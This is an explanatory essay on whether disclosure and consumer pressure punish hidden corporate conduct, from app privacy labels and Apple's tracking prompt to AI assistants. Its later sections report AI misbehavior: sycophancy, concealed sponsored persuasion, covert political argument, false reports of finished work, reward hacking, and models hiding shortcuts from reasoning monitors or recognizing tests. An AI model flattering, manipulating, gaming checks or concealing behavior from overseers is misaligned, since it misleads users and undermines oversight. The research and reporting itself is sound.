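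The quarter of apps that collected the least data had no detectable fall in downloads. Downloads of the apps with the largest market shares fell about 6 percentage points less than downloads of the others, probably because those apps were harder to replace. Both results fit the exit condition, which says that people compare the harm with what they would give up.

But a 14% drop in downloads is surprisingly large for a label that people had to scroll down to see. In April 2021, partway through the study, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users. This made it harder for developers to find new iPhone customers through advertising, and it had the largest effect on the apps that tracked users most. Downloads began to fall in the week an app published its label, so the new rule can't explain the start of the decline for apps that published labels in the winter. It may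 explain some of the later decline, which continued to the end of the study in August.

Developers also had some control over when their labels appeared, because Apple required one only when they next updated the app. Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found that developers were strategic about updates when their apps collected more intrusive data. The effect of the labels is therefore probably smaller than 14%, but it is unlikely to be zero because downloads fell suddenly in the week the labels were published. Downloads count only new users, so the result does not show whether people deleted apps they already had.

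Developers fill in their apps' privacy labels themselves. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 apps from the British App Store and found some labels inaccurate or misleading. Most of the apps that declared no data collection contained tracking software. Labels let buyers compare apps on data collection, a credence quality, but buyers still can't check whether the labels are accurate. A false label is worse than none because it takes customers away from rivals who filled theirs in honestly.

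### Dashboards that few people visit

Google and Facebook each offer pages where users can see data the company holds about them. Researchers have tested how people react to these pages and found nearly opposite results for the two companies.

In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021), Farke, Balash and colleagues had 153 Americans look through My Activity, Google's record of their searches, videos and map use. A third said they were surprised, many of them by how much Google had kept. Yet 40% became less concerned about Google's data collection, and only 15% became more concerned. Half planned no change in how they used Google, 26% planned some change and 25% were unsure; only nine people said they would use Google less.

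Arias-Cabarcos, Khalili and Strufe (2022), in *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'*, ran a similar test with 100 British Facebook users, using Off-Facebook Activity, a page that lists the other companies sending Facebook data about a user. One participant was appalled to find a bank on the list. Participants became less comfortable with the data collection, and 81% said they were now more likely to restrict it.

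The most likely reason for the difference is that people remember typing searches into Google, so My Activity shows them something they partly knew, whereas they had no idea that their bank was reporting to Facebook. If so, disclosure provokes a stronger reaction when the behavior was hidden, which is mildly encouraging for market discipline. But the two samples also came from different countries and recruitment sites. Both studies recorded people's intentions within minutes of the disclosure, and neither followed up to see what they did.

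Few users would have had that surprise on their own. More than a year after Facebook released its page worldwide, 85% of the participants had never heard of it, and only 36% of the Google users had visited My Activity before. A company can disclose a great deal and lose almost nothing if it publishes the information where customers rarely look.

### Refusing with one tap

App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced on April 26, 2021, requires an app to show a prompt before it can track a user across other companies' apps and websites. The user can allow or refuse tracking with one tap. Previously, apps could track anyone who had not turned tracking off in the phone's settings.

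Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the change with records from an advertising company that sees about 30 billion ad opportunities a day. Their figures for Apple users in the United States count people in proportion to the ads they see:

| | April 1, 2021 | March 31, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who refused tracking in the phone's settings | 21% | 46% |
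| Refusals among the other adults whom apps asked | – | 64% |
| Share of ads for which tracking was possible | 74% | 17% |

Apps asked 93% of the adults who had not already refused tracking in their settings. About 78% of adults refused tracking after the change, either in their settings or when an app asked, compared with 21% before it.

Other counts of how many users opted in vary widely. SlashGear's *Ad Networks Were Right To Be Horrified By Apple's App Tracking Rules* reported that only 4% of American users had done so by May 7, 2021, when many apps had probably not yet shown the prompt. eMarketer's *Advertising is still recovering after a year of AppTrackingTransparency* reported that 46% of users had consented a year after the launch. AppsFlyer, which sells advertising measurement, later put average consent at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany. Even by AppsFlyer's figures,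 about half of users refused, far more than had ever looked for the switch.

### What the refusals cost

Meta's chief financial officer said on the company's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (2022) that Apple's changes would cost it "on the order of $10 billion" in 2022. That is about 8% of Meta's 2021 revenue and twice the FTC's record penalty. If every user were worth the same, Meta would have had to lose about one in twelve of its users worldwide to lose that much revenue.

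Meta was partly guessing ("We can't be precise on this"), and it had a motive to blame Apple, whose rules it accused of favoring Google. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta's shares fell 25% the next day, but that drop doesn't measure the damage from the prompt, because Meta had also warned about competition from TikTok and about short videos that earned less.

Kraft and colleagues found that advertisers paid 51% more to reach a user they could track, which allows a rough independent check. If an untrackable ad is worth 1, the average ad was worth 0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26 = 1.38 before the change, when 74% were trackable, and 0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83 = 1.09 after it, when 17% were. That is a fall of 21%. They measured the price gap only in February 2022, so this calculation assumes it was the same a year earlier. The estimate covers American Apple users, but most of Meta's users are abroad and many have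 Android phones, so a company-wide loss of 8% is plausible.

Businesses that had hidden nothing also bore much of the cost. Online shops that depended most on Meta's ads had revenue growth 37% lower than that of advertisers who spread their ad budgets more widely, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But few developers gave up on advertising. Over four years, the prompt raised the share of apps charging an upfront price by only 0.07 percentage points, PPC Land reports.

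Some apps also worked around a refusal. Kollnig and colleagues found that the share of apps able to read Apple's advertising identifier fell from about 51% to 25%, but many still collected device details that can be combined to identify the device, which is called fingerprinting. The prompt thus reduced one hidden behavior but gave firms a reason to adopt fingerprinting, which Apple forbids but users can't see.

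### Effort or indifference?

Many Americans probably disliked tracking before the prompt appeared but did not know about the switch or did not bother to look for it, since the number who disliked tracking is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled within a year. If so, the 21% who had opted out before the prompt were a poor measure of how many people minded. By the same reasoning, the small number who left Facebook or Windows understates how many objected.

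The prompt did more than make refusing easier, though. It also told people about tracking just before it started, and it changed the default from consent to no tracking. Refusals in the phone's settings more than doubled as well, even though that route was still inconvenient. Some people may have become more aware of tracking, and others may have wanted the prompts to stop. We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed.

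A more serious objection is that users lost nothing by refusing, so many of their preferences may have been weak. eMarketer reports that people were 30% more likely to consent if they saw the prompt when they first opened an app than if they saw it later, whereas someone with a firm view would answer the same way at either time. The same objection applies to the Windows telemetry choice.

People seem less interested in privacy when they have to pay for it. In the study of My Activity, 48% of participants would pay nothing for a version of Google that did not collect their data, and only ten of the 153 would pay more than $10 a month. Google earned roughly $12 a month from each American user. ITIF (2021), a think tank skeptical of data regulation, reports that a survey of users of Alipay, a Chinese payment app, found no relationship between people's stated privacy preferences and how often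 they shared data with outside programs. But people who use more services also have more data to worry about, which could hide a tendency for concerned people to share less.

The objection is right about customers leaving, and the 78% can't be read as the share who are waiting to leave. It matters less for the firm's finances, because a weak preference that most users could easily act on cost Meta more than a strong preference that few could act on.

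### Taking a number or a file to a rival

The best measurements of what happens when switching becomes easier come from the telephone industry. Customers lost their number when they changed carriers until regulators required companies to let them keep it. The United States extended this right to mobile phones in November 2003. Minjung Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that within seven months average prices had fallen by about 1% for the smallest plans, 5% for medium ones and 7% for the largest. Customers who never switched also benefited, because carriers had to compete harder to keep them.

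*Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Sean Lyons, 2006) compared countries and found more switching and lower prices where customers could move their number to a new carrier within about five days. Where the transfer took longer, the legal right to keep a number had little measurable effect.

These results are only partly relevant to hidden behavior, because customers can compare two phone bills but not two companies' secret data practices.

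The GDPR created a similar right for data in 2018. People can ask a company for the personal data they provided, in a common machine-readable format, and have it sent directly to a rival where technically feasible. *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson, 2019) reports the results of 230 such requests. The files came in many formats, not all of which met the law's requirements. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to provide continuous, real-time access to data. No estimate of these rules' effects on switching or prices is as good as those for telephone number portability.

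Letting people move their data between social networks is likely to increase switching less than letting phone customers keep their numbers. Phone networks connect to one another, so a customer who takes a number to a new carrier can still call everyone. Someone who moves ten years of photographs from Facebook to a new network can't use it to reach friends who stayed on Facebook.

### Browsing after the GDPR

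The GDPR also made data collection far more visible, through consent banners and well-publicized fines. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) compared traffic covered by the law with traffic outside it, including American traffic, on 6,387 websites. Weekly visits fell by about 5% within three months and 10% after 18 months. Most of the loss came from fewer visitors, as those who remained visited almost as often as before. Nearly a quarter of the websites gained visits.

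The timing of the decline fits greater awareness of privacy, which should have had more effect when enforcement brought the subject back into the news. The decline was steepest seven to nine months after the law took effect, around the time France fined Google €50 million. Annoyance at the banners does not fit the data. Visits did not drop when the banners appeared and then recover as people got used to them, nor did more visitors leave at the first page.

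That pattern fits awareness as the cause but doesn't establish it. The law also made it harder for websites to attract visitors with targeted advertising, which would also reduce visits, and Miller and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects with their data. Websites in privacy-sensitive industries lost 7% of their visits, while others lost 12%. If the law had simply alarmed people about privacy, the privacy-sensitive websites should have lost more. The researchers suggest that the law may have reassured users where their data was most sensitive. That explanation is hard to refute, because it allows awareness to drive people away from some websites and toward others. Some of the measured fall may also be visits that went unrecorded because people declined tracking.

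### Which measures reached the firm's revenue?

| Measure | What users gained | Effect on firms |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy labels | A summary before downloading | iPhone app revenue down by as much as 15% |
| Dashboards | A record they could look up | None measured; users reported intentions |
| Tracking prompt | Refusal with one tap | About $10 billion for Meta in 2022, by its own estimate |
| Number portability | A switch that kept their number | American mobile prices down 1 to 7% |
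| Data portability | A copy of their data | No reliable measurement |
| GDPR as a whole | Consent requests and news of fines | Visits down 10%; cause uncertain |

The labels and the prompt reached people while they were making a choice, and both applied to every competitor on the iPhone. The dashboards had neither advantage, and so far they have a measured effect only on what people know and what they say they will do. Information seems to be much less useful to customers after they choose than just before.

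Firms did not voluntarily adopt any of the measures that cost them money. Apple could impose the labels and the prompt because apps need its permission to reach iPhone users, and its own advertising business stood to gain. Governments imposed number portability and the GDPR. Customers responded in large numbers, but only after a more powerful company or a regulator had made it easy to do so.

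## Can users tell when an AI assistant misbehaves?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have nothing like Apple's privacy labels or tracking prompt to warn users about most of what can go wrong. Each assistant combines a language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation) with instructions from the company that runs it, and users normally see neither.

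Assistants should be easier to police than smart speakers or Windows telemetry, because many of their faults appear in the answers, which the user reads. But each user sees only one answer and doesn't know what the assistant would have written without the fault. Someone who could compare thousands of conversations would often be able to work that out.

| Hidden behavior | What one user sees | What a comparison of many conversations would show |
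|---|---|---|
| Unannounced change of model or instructions | Answers that seem slightly better or worse | A shift on a particular date |
| Undisclosed use of conversations | Nothing | Usually nothing, unless it affects later answers or ads |
| Paid or slanted recommendations | A confident recommendation | Praise for a product only when its maker pays |
| Flattery | Encouraging advice | Both sides of one quarrel hearing that they are right |
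| False reports of work done | A message that the job is finished | Reports that don't match what the assistant did |

### A different model behind the same name

Businesses usually send text to a model through an interface and receive an answer. Large models are expensive to run, so a company that hosts one could save money by quietly substituting a smaller model or a compressed version of the same one. Asking the model what it is does not help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models can report little more than their family name, and that a host can instruct them to give a false one. They also found that compression can rarely be detected from text alone.

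Statistical tests work better when the tester has a genuine copy for comparison. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from 31 commercial interfaces to four of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run. They tested whether the answers could plausibly have come from the models Meta had released, and found that the answers from 11 interfaces could not. This does not prove cheating, since a host may alter a model to add a feature, but customers had no easy way to know about the change.

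Unofficial resellers look worse. Of the 24 reseller interfaces that *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined, 11 failed a check of whether they served the model they advertised. Two that claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of cheaper Chinese models. Crude swaps like these are fairly easy to catch. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy.

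Outsiders can also watch for changes over time. Before a model writes each word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some interfaces return the most likely candidates with their probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 interfaces every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first word of the reply.

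These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged each candidate's log probability over 24 readings, compared it with the average over the next 24, and took the mean difference across all candidates. They counted a change only if this figure was large and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per interface every 14 months. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

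The method costs about 14 cents a year per interface, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the interfaces on one large marketplace returned and which ordinary chat windows don't show. Nearly all the suspected changes involved freely downloadable models, and none involved the 19 OpenAI interfaces in the sample, so the study is weak evidence of how often the best-known assistants change without notice.

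Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest host can also recognize common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Volkswagen and Honey evaded testers in much the same way.

### Where the conversations go

Undisclosed use of conversations leaves the fewest traces. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot, built for an advertising experiment, that inferred users' interests, personality and demographics from at most 30 minutes of chat. The chatbot used the profile to help choose which products to promote, so a suspicious user could have mentioned an invented hobby and checked whether related products appeared.

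That trick fails if the company uses the profile for something else. If it sells conversations, trains a new model on them or lets staff read them, the answers stay the same, so no number of test conversations would reveal it. As with telemetry, someone with access to the company's systems or documents has to discover it.

### Advertising inside the answer

People can scroll past an ad beside search results, but they may not be able to skip a paid recommendation that an assistant works into its answer. Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled targeted ads, or labeled targeted ads. Even among those given labeled ads, 49% noticed no ads. People rated the answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than the answers without ads. But once they learned about the ads, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

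*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured both what people chose and what they thought. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

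| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

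The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged over all participants. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it also concealed its aim. People who did notice were usually right about which book it was promoting.

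The chatbot's most effective technique was to make unsponsored books sound less appealing, either by adding caveats or by describing them flatly and briefly. A reader who sees a lukewarm description of a novel has no reason to be suspicious, because some novels deserve one. The pattern was obvious to the researchers because they knew which books were sponsored and could compare descriptions across hundreds of conversations.

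Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after the researchers explained the manipulation. Among those who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points from roughly a third, so about one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. Hardly anyone who had used search instead changed their mind. People evidently disliked the manipulation, but not enough for most of them to give up a book they now wanted. This result is a poor guide to how people would react if the product were a mortgage or a medicine rather than a cheap e-book.

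The label reduced sponsored choices by less than 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment on policy opinions, where telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. At the end of the experiment, 79% of participants remembered the disclosure.

The statement of intent may have worked better than the "Sponsored" label because it describes the chatbot rather than the product. But Salvi and colleagues had also warned their participants that the chatbot would promote some books, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may also guard their political opinions more carefully than their taste in novels. Both kinds of notice depend on the company admitting what it is doing.

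Users can also protect themselves without detecting misbehavior. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested models that had been instructed to favor a sponsor. Adding a short request for a comparison of the options cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% across ten freely available models, and from 53% to zero in two older OpenAI models. This is a good habit, although a company could presumably write instructions that slant the comparison too.

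### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in the book experiment typically finished in 11 minutes, but regular users have far longer to become suspicious. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a purpose-built assistant with web search, voice and most other features of a commercial one. After the participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

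For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while one open conversation moved it 21 points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though a finer scale built from three questions showed a small shift. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and about 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that steered people toward economic topics.

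People noticed the covert persuasion only slightly. On a five-point scale, the covert group rated the assistant 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than people with the unmodified assistant did, and 0.12 points higher for bias. The open conversation raised the persuasion rating about 12 times as much. A 0.13-point average increase could mean that about one person in eight raised their rating by a full point and nobody else changed theirs. If only the 60% who encountered the argument reacted, they raised their ratings by about 0.22 points on average.

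The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on each measure. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, because a company that slants its assistant may lose customers even if they can't say what is wrong. This is the best experimental evidence that markets discipline companies for hidden behavior in their assistants.

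This evidence isn't strong, though. The differences are barely statistically significant. The participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so they were probably more alert than ordinary users. Their trust in the assistant and the number of messages they sent did not fall measurably, but the message count is a poor test here because the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

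Users who vaguely sense bias are also far from discovering the instruction. No single user could have known that the assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor could have found this out by posing as both and asking enough questions about jobs and money.

Both experiments suggest that concealment makes persuasion less effective. It reduced the number of sponsored books chosen through the bookselling chatbot by a third, but that number was still twice what chance would produce. Covert political argument had much less effect, most likely because shoppers ask an assistant what to buy, but few people ask it about basic income. Hidden commercial influence is therefore probably the more serious problem, at least for now.

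### Flattery, which users prefer

People who discover that a recommendation was paid for tend to resent it. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of accuracy, is harder for a market to correct because users tend to like it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy was. They selected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models of the time sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

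They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants read an AI's verdict on an invented dispute. In the other, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical version of the same model. After these live discussions, those who had used the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends.

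In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They described it as objective or fair about as often as the critical model, so most of them evidently did not recognize the flattery.

These figures probably overstate people's taste for flattery. In the live experiment, the critical version was instructed to treat the user's behavior as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants were therefore choosing between flattery and harsh criticism, and a tactful, balanced version might have done better against the flattering one. They also reported their intentions right after a single session. Even so, it would be surprising if people actually preferred an assistant that flattered them less.

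If users don't notice that an AI assistant is flattering them, competition pushes companies toward flattery. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so answers that please users shape the next version. A company choosing between two versions will also see that people return more often to the one that agrees with them. Suppose a company with 10 million users would lose 2% of them by releasing an honest version, and each user is worth $200 over a lifetime. Fixing the flattery would then cost the company $40 million, and much of that would go to rivals that still flatter their users. A firm that secretly collects data at least risks losing customers when the truth comes out, but a firm with a flattering assistant risks losing them when it fixes the problem.

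One good reply is that people may learn over time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences could shift once flattery becomes visible, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. This seems plausible where bad advice has clear consequences. A user whose assistant praised a hopeless business plan will find out when the business fails. But if the assistant took the user's side in a quarrel and the friend stops calling, the user may just blame the friend. Neither of these experiments lasted long enough to show how much users learn.

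The second reply is that professional buyers want accuracy and can test for it. An insurer could give several assistants 500 old claims with known outcomes, add a misleading hint to half of them, and count how often each assistant followed the hint. Companies that sell to such buyers have a strong reason to make their assistants less likely to agree with errors, and household users may benefit if they get the same model. But an insurer has no reason to test advice about a family quarrel, which has no known right answer to check against. The seller can also give its consumer product different instructions. Professional buyers probably protect other users fairly well against assistants that agree with factual errors, but much less against flattering personal advice.

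### Work that nobody checked

AI assistants increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A user may ask one to repair a program or reconcile accounts, then read a short report that everything is done. If the report is false, a programmer who runs the code may find out within minutes, but people often delegate work because they lack the time or skill to check it. A tester could give the assistant many tasks with known answers and measure how often its reports disagree with the logs of what it did.

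During training, developers reward a model when its work passes an automatic check, and the model may learn shortcuts that pass the check without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can look for signs of reward hacking there.

Developers can lose the ability to spot misbehavior in a model's written reasoning because of how they train it. If they penalize the model for discussing shortcuts there, it may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. Anyone who read only the reasoning would then think the problem was shrinking when it might not be. Researchers who study this kind of monitoring therefore often advise developers not to penalize the reasoning itself. If a developer with full access can be misled, a customer reading the final report has little chance of noticing the shortcuts.

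### Who can find what users cannot

Researchers can pose as thousands of different users, so they are well suited to finding slanted answers, flattery and changes of model. As Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent audits could detect it. Journalists can run smaller versions of these tests, but their biggest advantage is probably their sources. An employee who saw a secret instruction to favor an advertiser could show it to reporters, as a contractor did with Google's voice recordings.

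Outside evaluators traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some problems arise during training or while a company uses the model internally. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, wants evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees.

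On October 15, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the six-member team can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still remove confidential information.

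The first results show how much that exception can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This was still an improvement on some earlier arrangements, such as the one in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

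On November 16, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and that they may publicly explain the limits on what they can see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

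Transluce, a research organization, has the assignment most relevant to the faults in this section. Its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Most of the other announced work concerns severe risks, such as models that undermine human control. The assessments may well uncover false reports of work, but they can't be counted on to find paid recommendations or undisclosed uses of conversations.

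Some critics doubt that evaluators in this position can restrain a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that METR has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. This second objection seems right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, could withdraw its evaluator's access. Still, evaluators who can't order a company to change anything can tell its customers what they found, unless those findings are redacted.

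## What has backlash against AI assistants achieved so far?

Ordinary users, not the companies' own evaluators, first noticed most of the faults that AI companies have corrected under public pressure. These faults were crude, unlike the slanted recommendations that shoppers missed in experiments or the flattery that people mistook for fairness. For example, assistants gushed over terrible ideas, brought up South African politics in answers about baseball, or put Chinese characters into English sentences. Users also posted screenshots, which showed others that they were not the only ones affected.

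| Episode | What users did not know | Who noticed | Company's response | Did the problem return? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | An update had changed its behavior | Users, within days | Withdrew the update | Only in milder form | Safer |
| Grok's political answers, May 2025 | Someone had changed its instructions | Users, within hours | Published the instructions | Yes, in July | Partly more open |
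| ChatGPT conversations on Google, July 2025 | Strangers could find shared chats | A news site | Removed the option | Not at OpenAI | More private |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Nothing; the decision was open | Users, at once | Restored it for subscribers | Removed again in February 2026 | Popular but riskier |
| Faulty Claude answers, August 2025 | Bugs that Anthropic had missed too | Users, within weeks | Fixed the bugs | New faults in 2026 | More reliable |
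| Messages sent to another model, September 2025 | Which model was answering | Users | Explained the practice and continued | It did not stop | Slightly more open |
| Suggestions resembling ads, December 2025 | Why a brand had appeared | Users | Turned them off | Labeled ads followed | More honest |

No published figures show how many users left over any of these episodes.

### The update that flattered too much

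On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost anything. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had agreed with its critics. It adjusted the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, so the flattering model was in full use for only three or four days. But about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

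The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI uses in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and the company had no formal test for it at that stage. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over its testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

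The flattering version thus did better in OpenAI's own data, as expected from the experiments on sycophancy. The company still withdrew it, before it could have learned much about cancellations. Of all the episodes, this is the best example of complaints making an assistant safer despite commercial evidence in favor of keeping the flattery. The complaints worked because the flattery was absurd enough to be funny. A milder version would have passed the same tests, and users would have shared far fewer screenshots of it.

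OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch even if trial users liked the model, and to announce small updates. Outsiders can check only the last of these promises. The rollback did not end the problem. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discussed it again after *The New York Times* described people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling".

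### The model that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. OpenAI said GPT-5 gave flattering answers in under 6% of cases in a test designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users thought GPT-5 was cold. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had come to treat it as a companion.

The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, who had it within a week. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier and said it found no increase in flattery in its tests.

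Nothing was hidden in this episode, so it is not evidence about whether users discover misbehavior. It does show that public pressure does not necessarily favor safety. Users got OpenAI to withdraw a flattering model in April and to restore a fairly flattering one, GPT-4o, in August, each within a few days. Their complaint in August was reasonable, since they had lost overnight a product they relied on. But lawsuits filed from that month onward alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged users' delusions or suicides. OpenAI disputed the allegations.

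OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Like Amazon's figure for its little-used Alexa setting, this understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that spring that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. If the 0.1% is a share of roughly 900 million users, about 900,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day, or nearly 2% of subscribers.

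Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give in. By then far fewer people used the model and a growing number of lawsuits involved it, so OpenAI probably had more to lose by keeping it than by removing it.

### A different model, without a notice

In late September 2025, some subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering part of their conversation, with no notice of the switch on the screen. OpenAI had announced on September 2 that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer, but few users connected that announcement with the switch.

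Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a system that moved individual messages to a different model when the subject was sensitive or emotional. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, and OpenAI kept the system.

OpenAI's model switch counts as hidden behavior, even though its purpose was safety, because subscribers were paying to choose their model and could not easily see when OpenAI overrode that choice. Subscribers who complained got an explanation but little else. A short notice on each affected message would have made ChatGPT more transparent without making it less safe, though it might have irritated users who had just confided in the chatbot.

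### Grok's instructions

Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers posts on Musk's social network, X. For several hours on May 14, 2025, it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users spotted this in their own conversations. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions early that morning.

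xAI promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February. On that occasion Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

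Publishing the instructions was a more useful concession than an apology because outsiders could now inspect them. The first serious test came within eight weeks, on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI later blamed several lines of instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison checked the history of the published instructions and found that they had never included that line.

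xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended a system that would do so automatically whenever the real instructions changed. Even a complete copy would leave out what a model learned in training. Readers would also have to trust that xAI was publishing the instructions it used.

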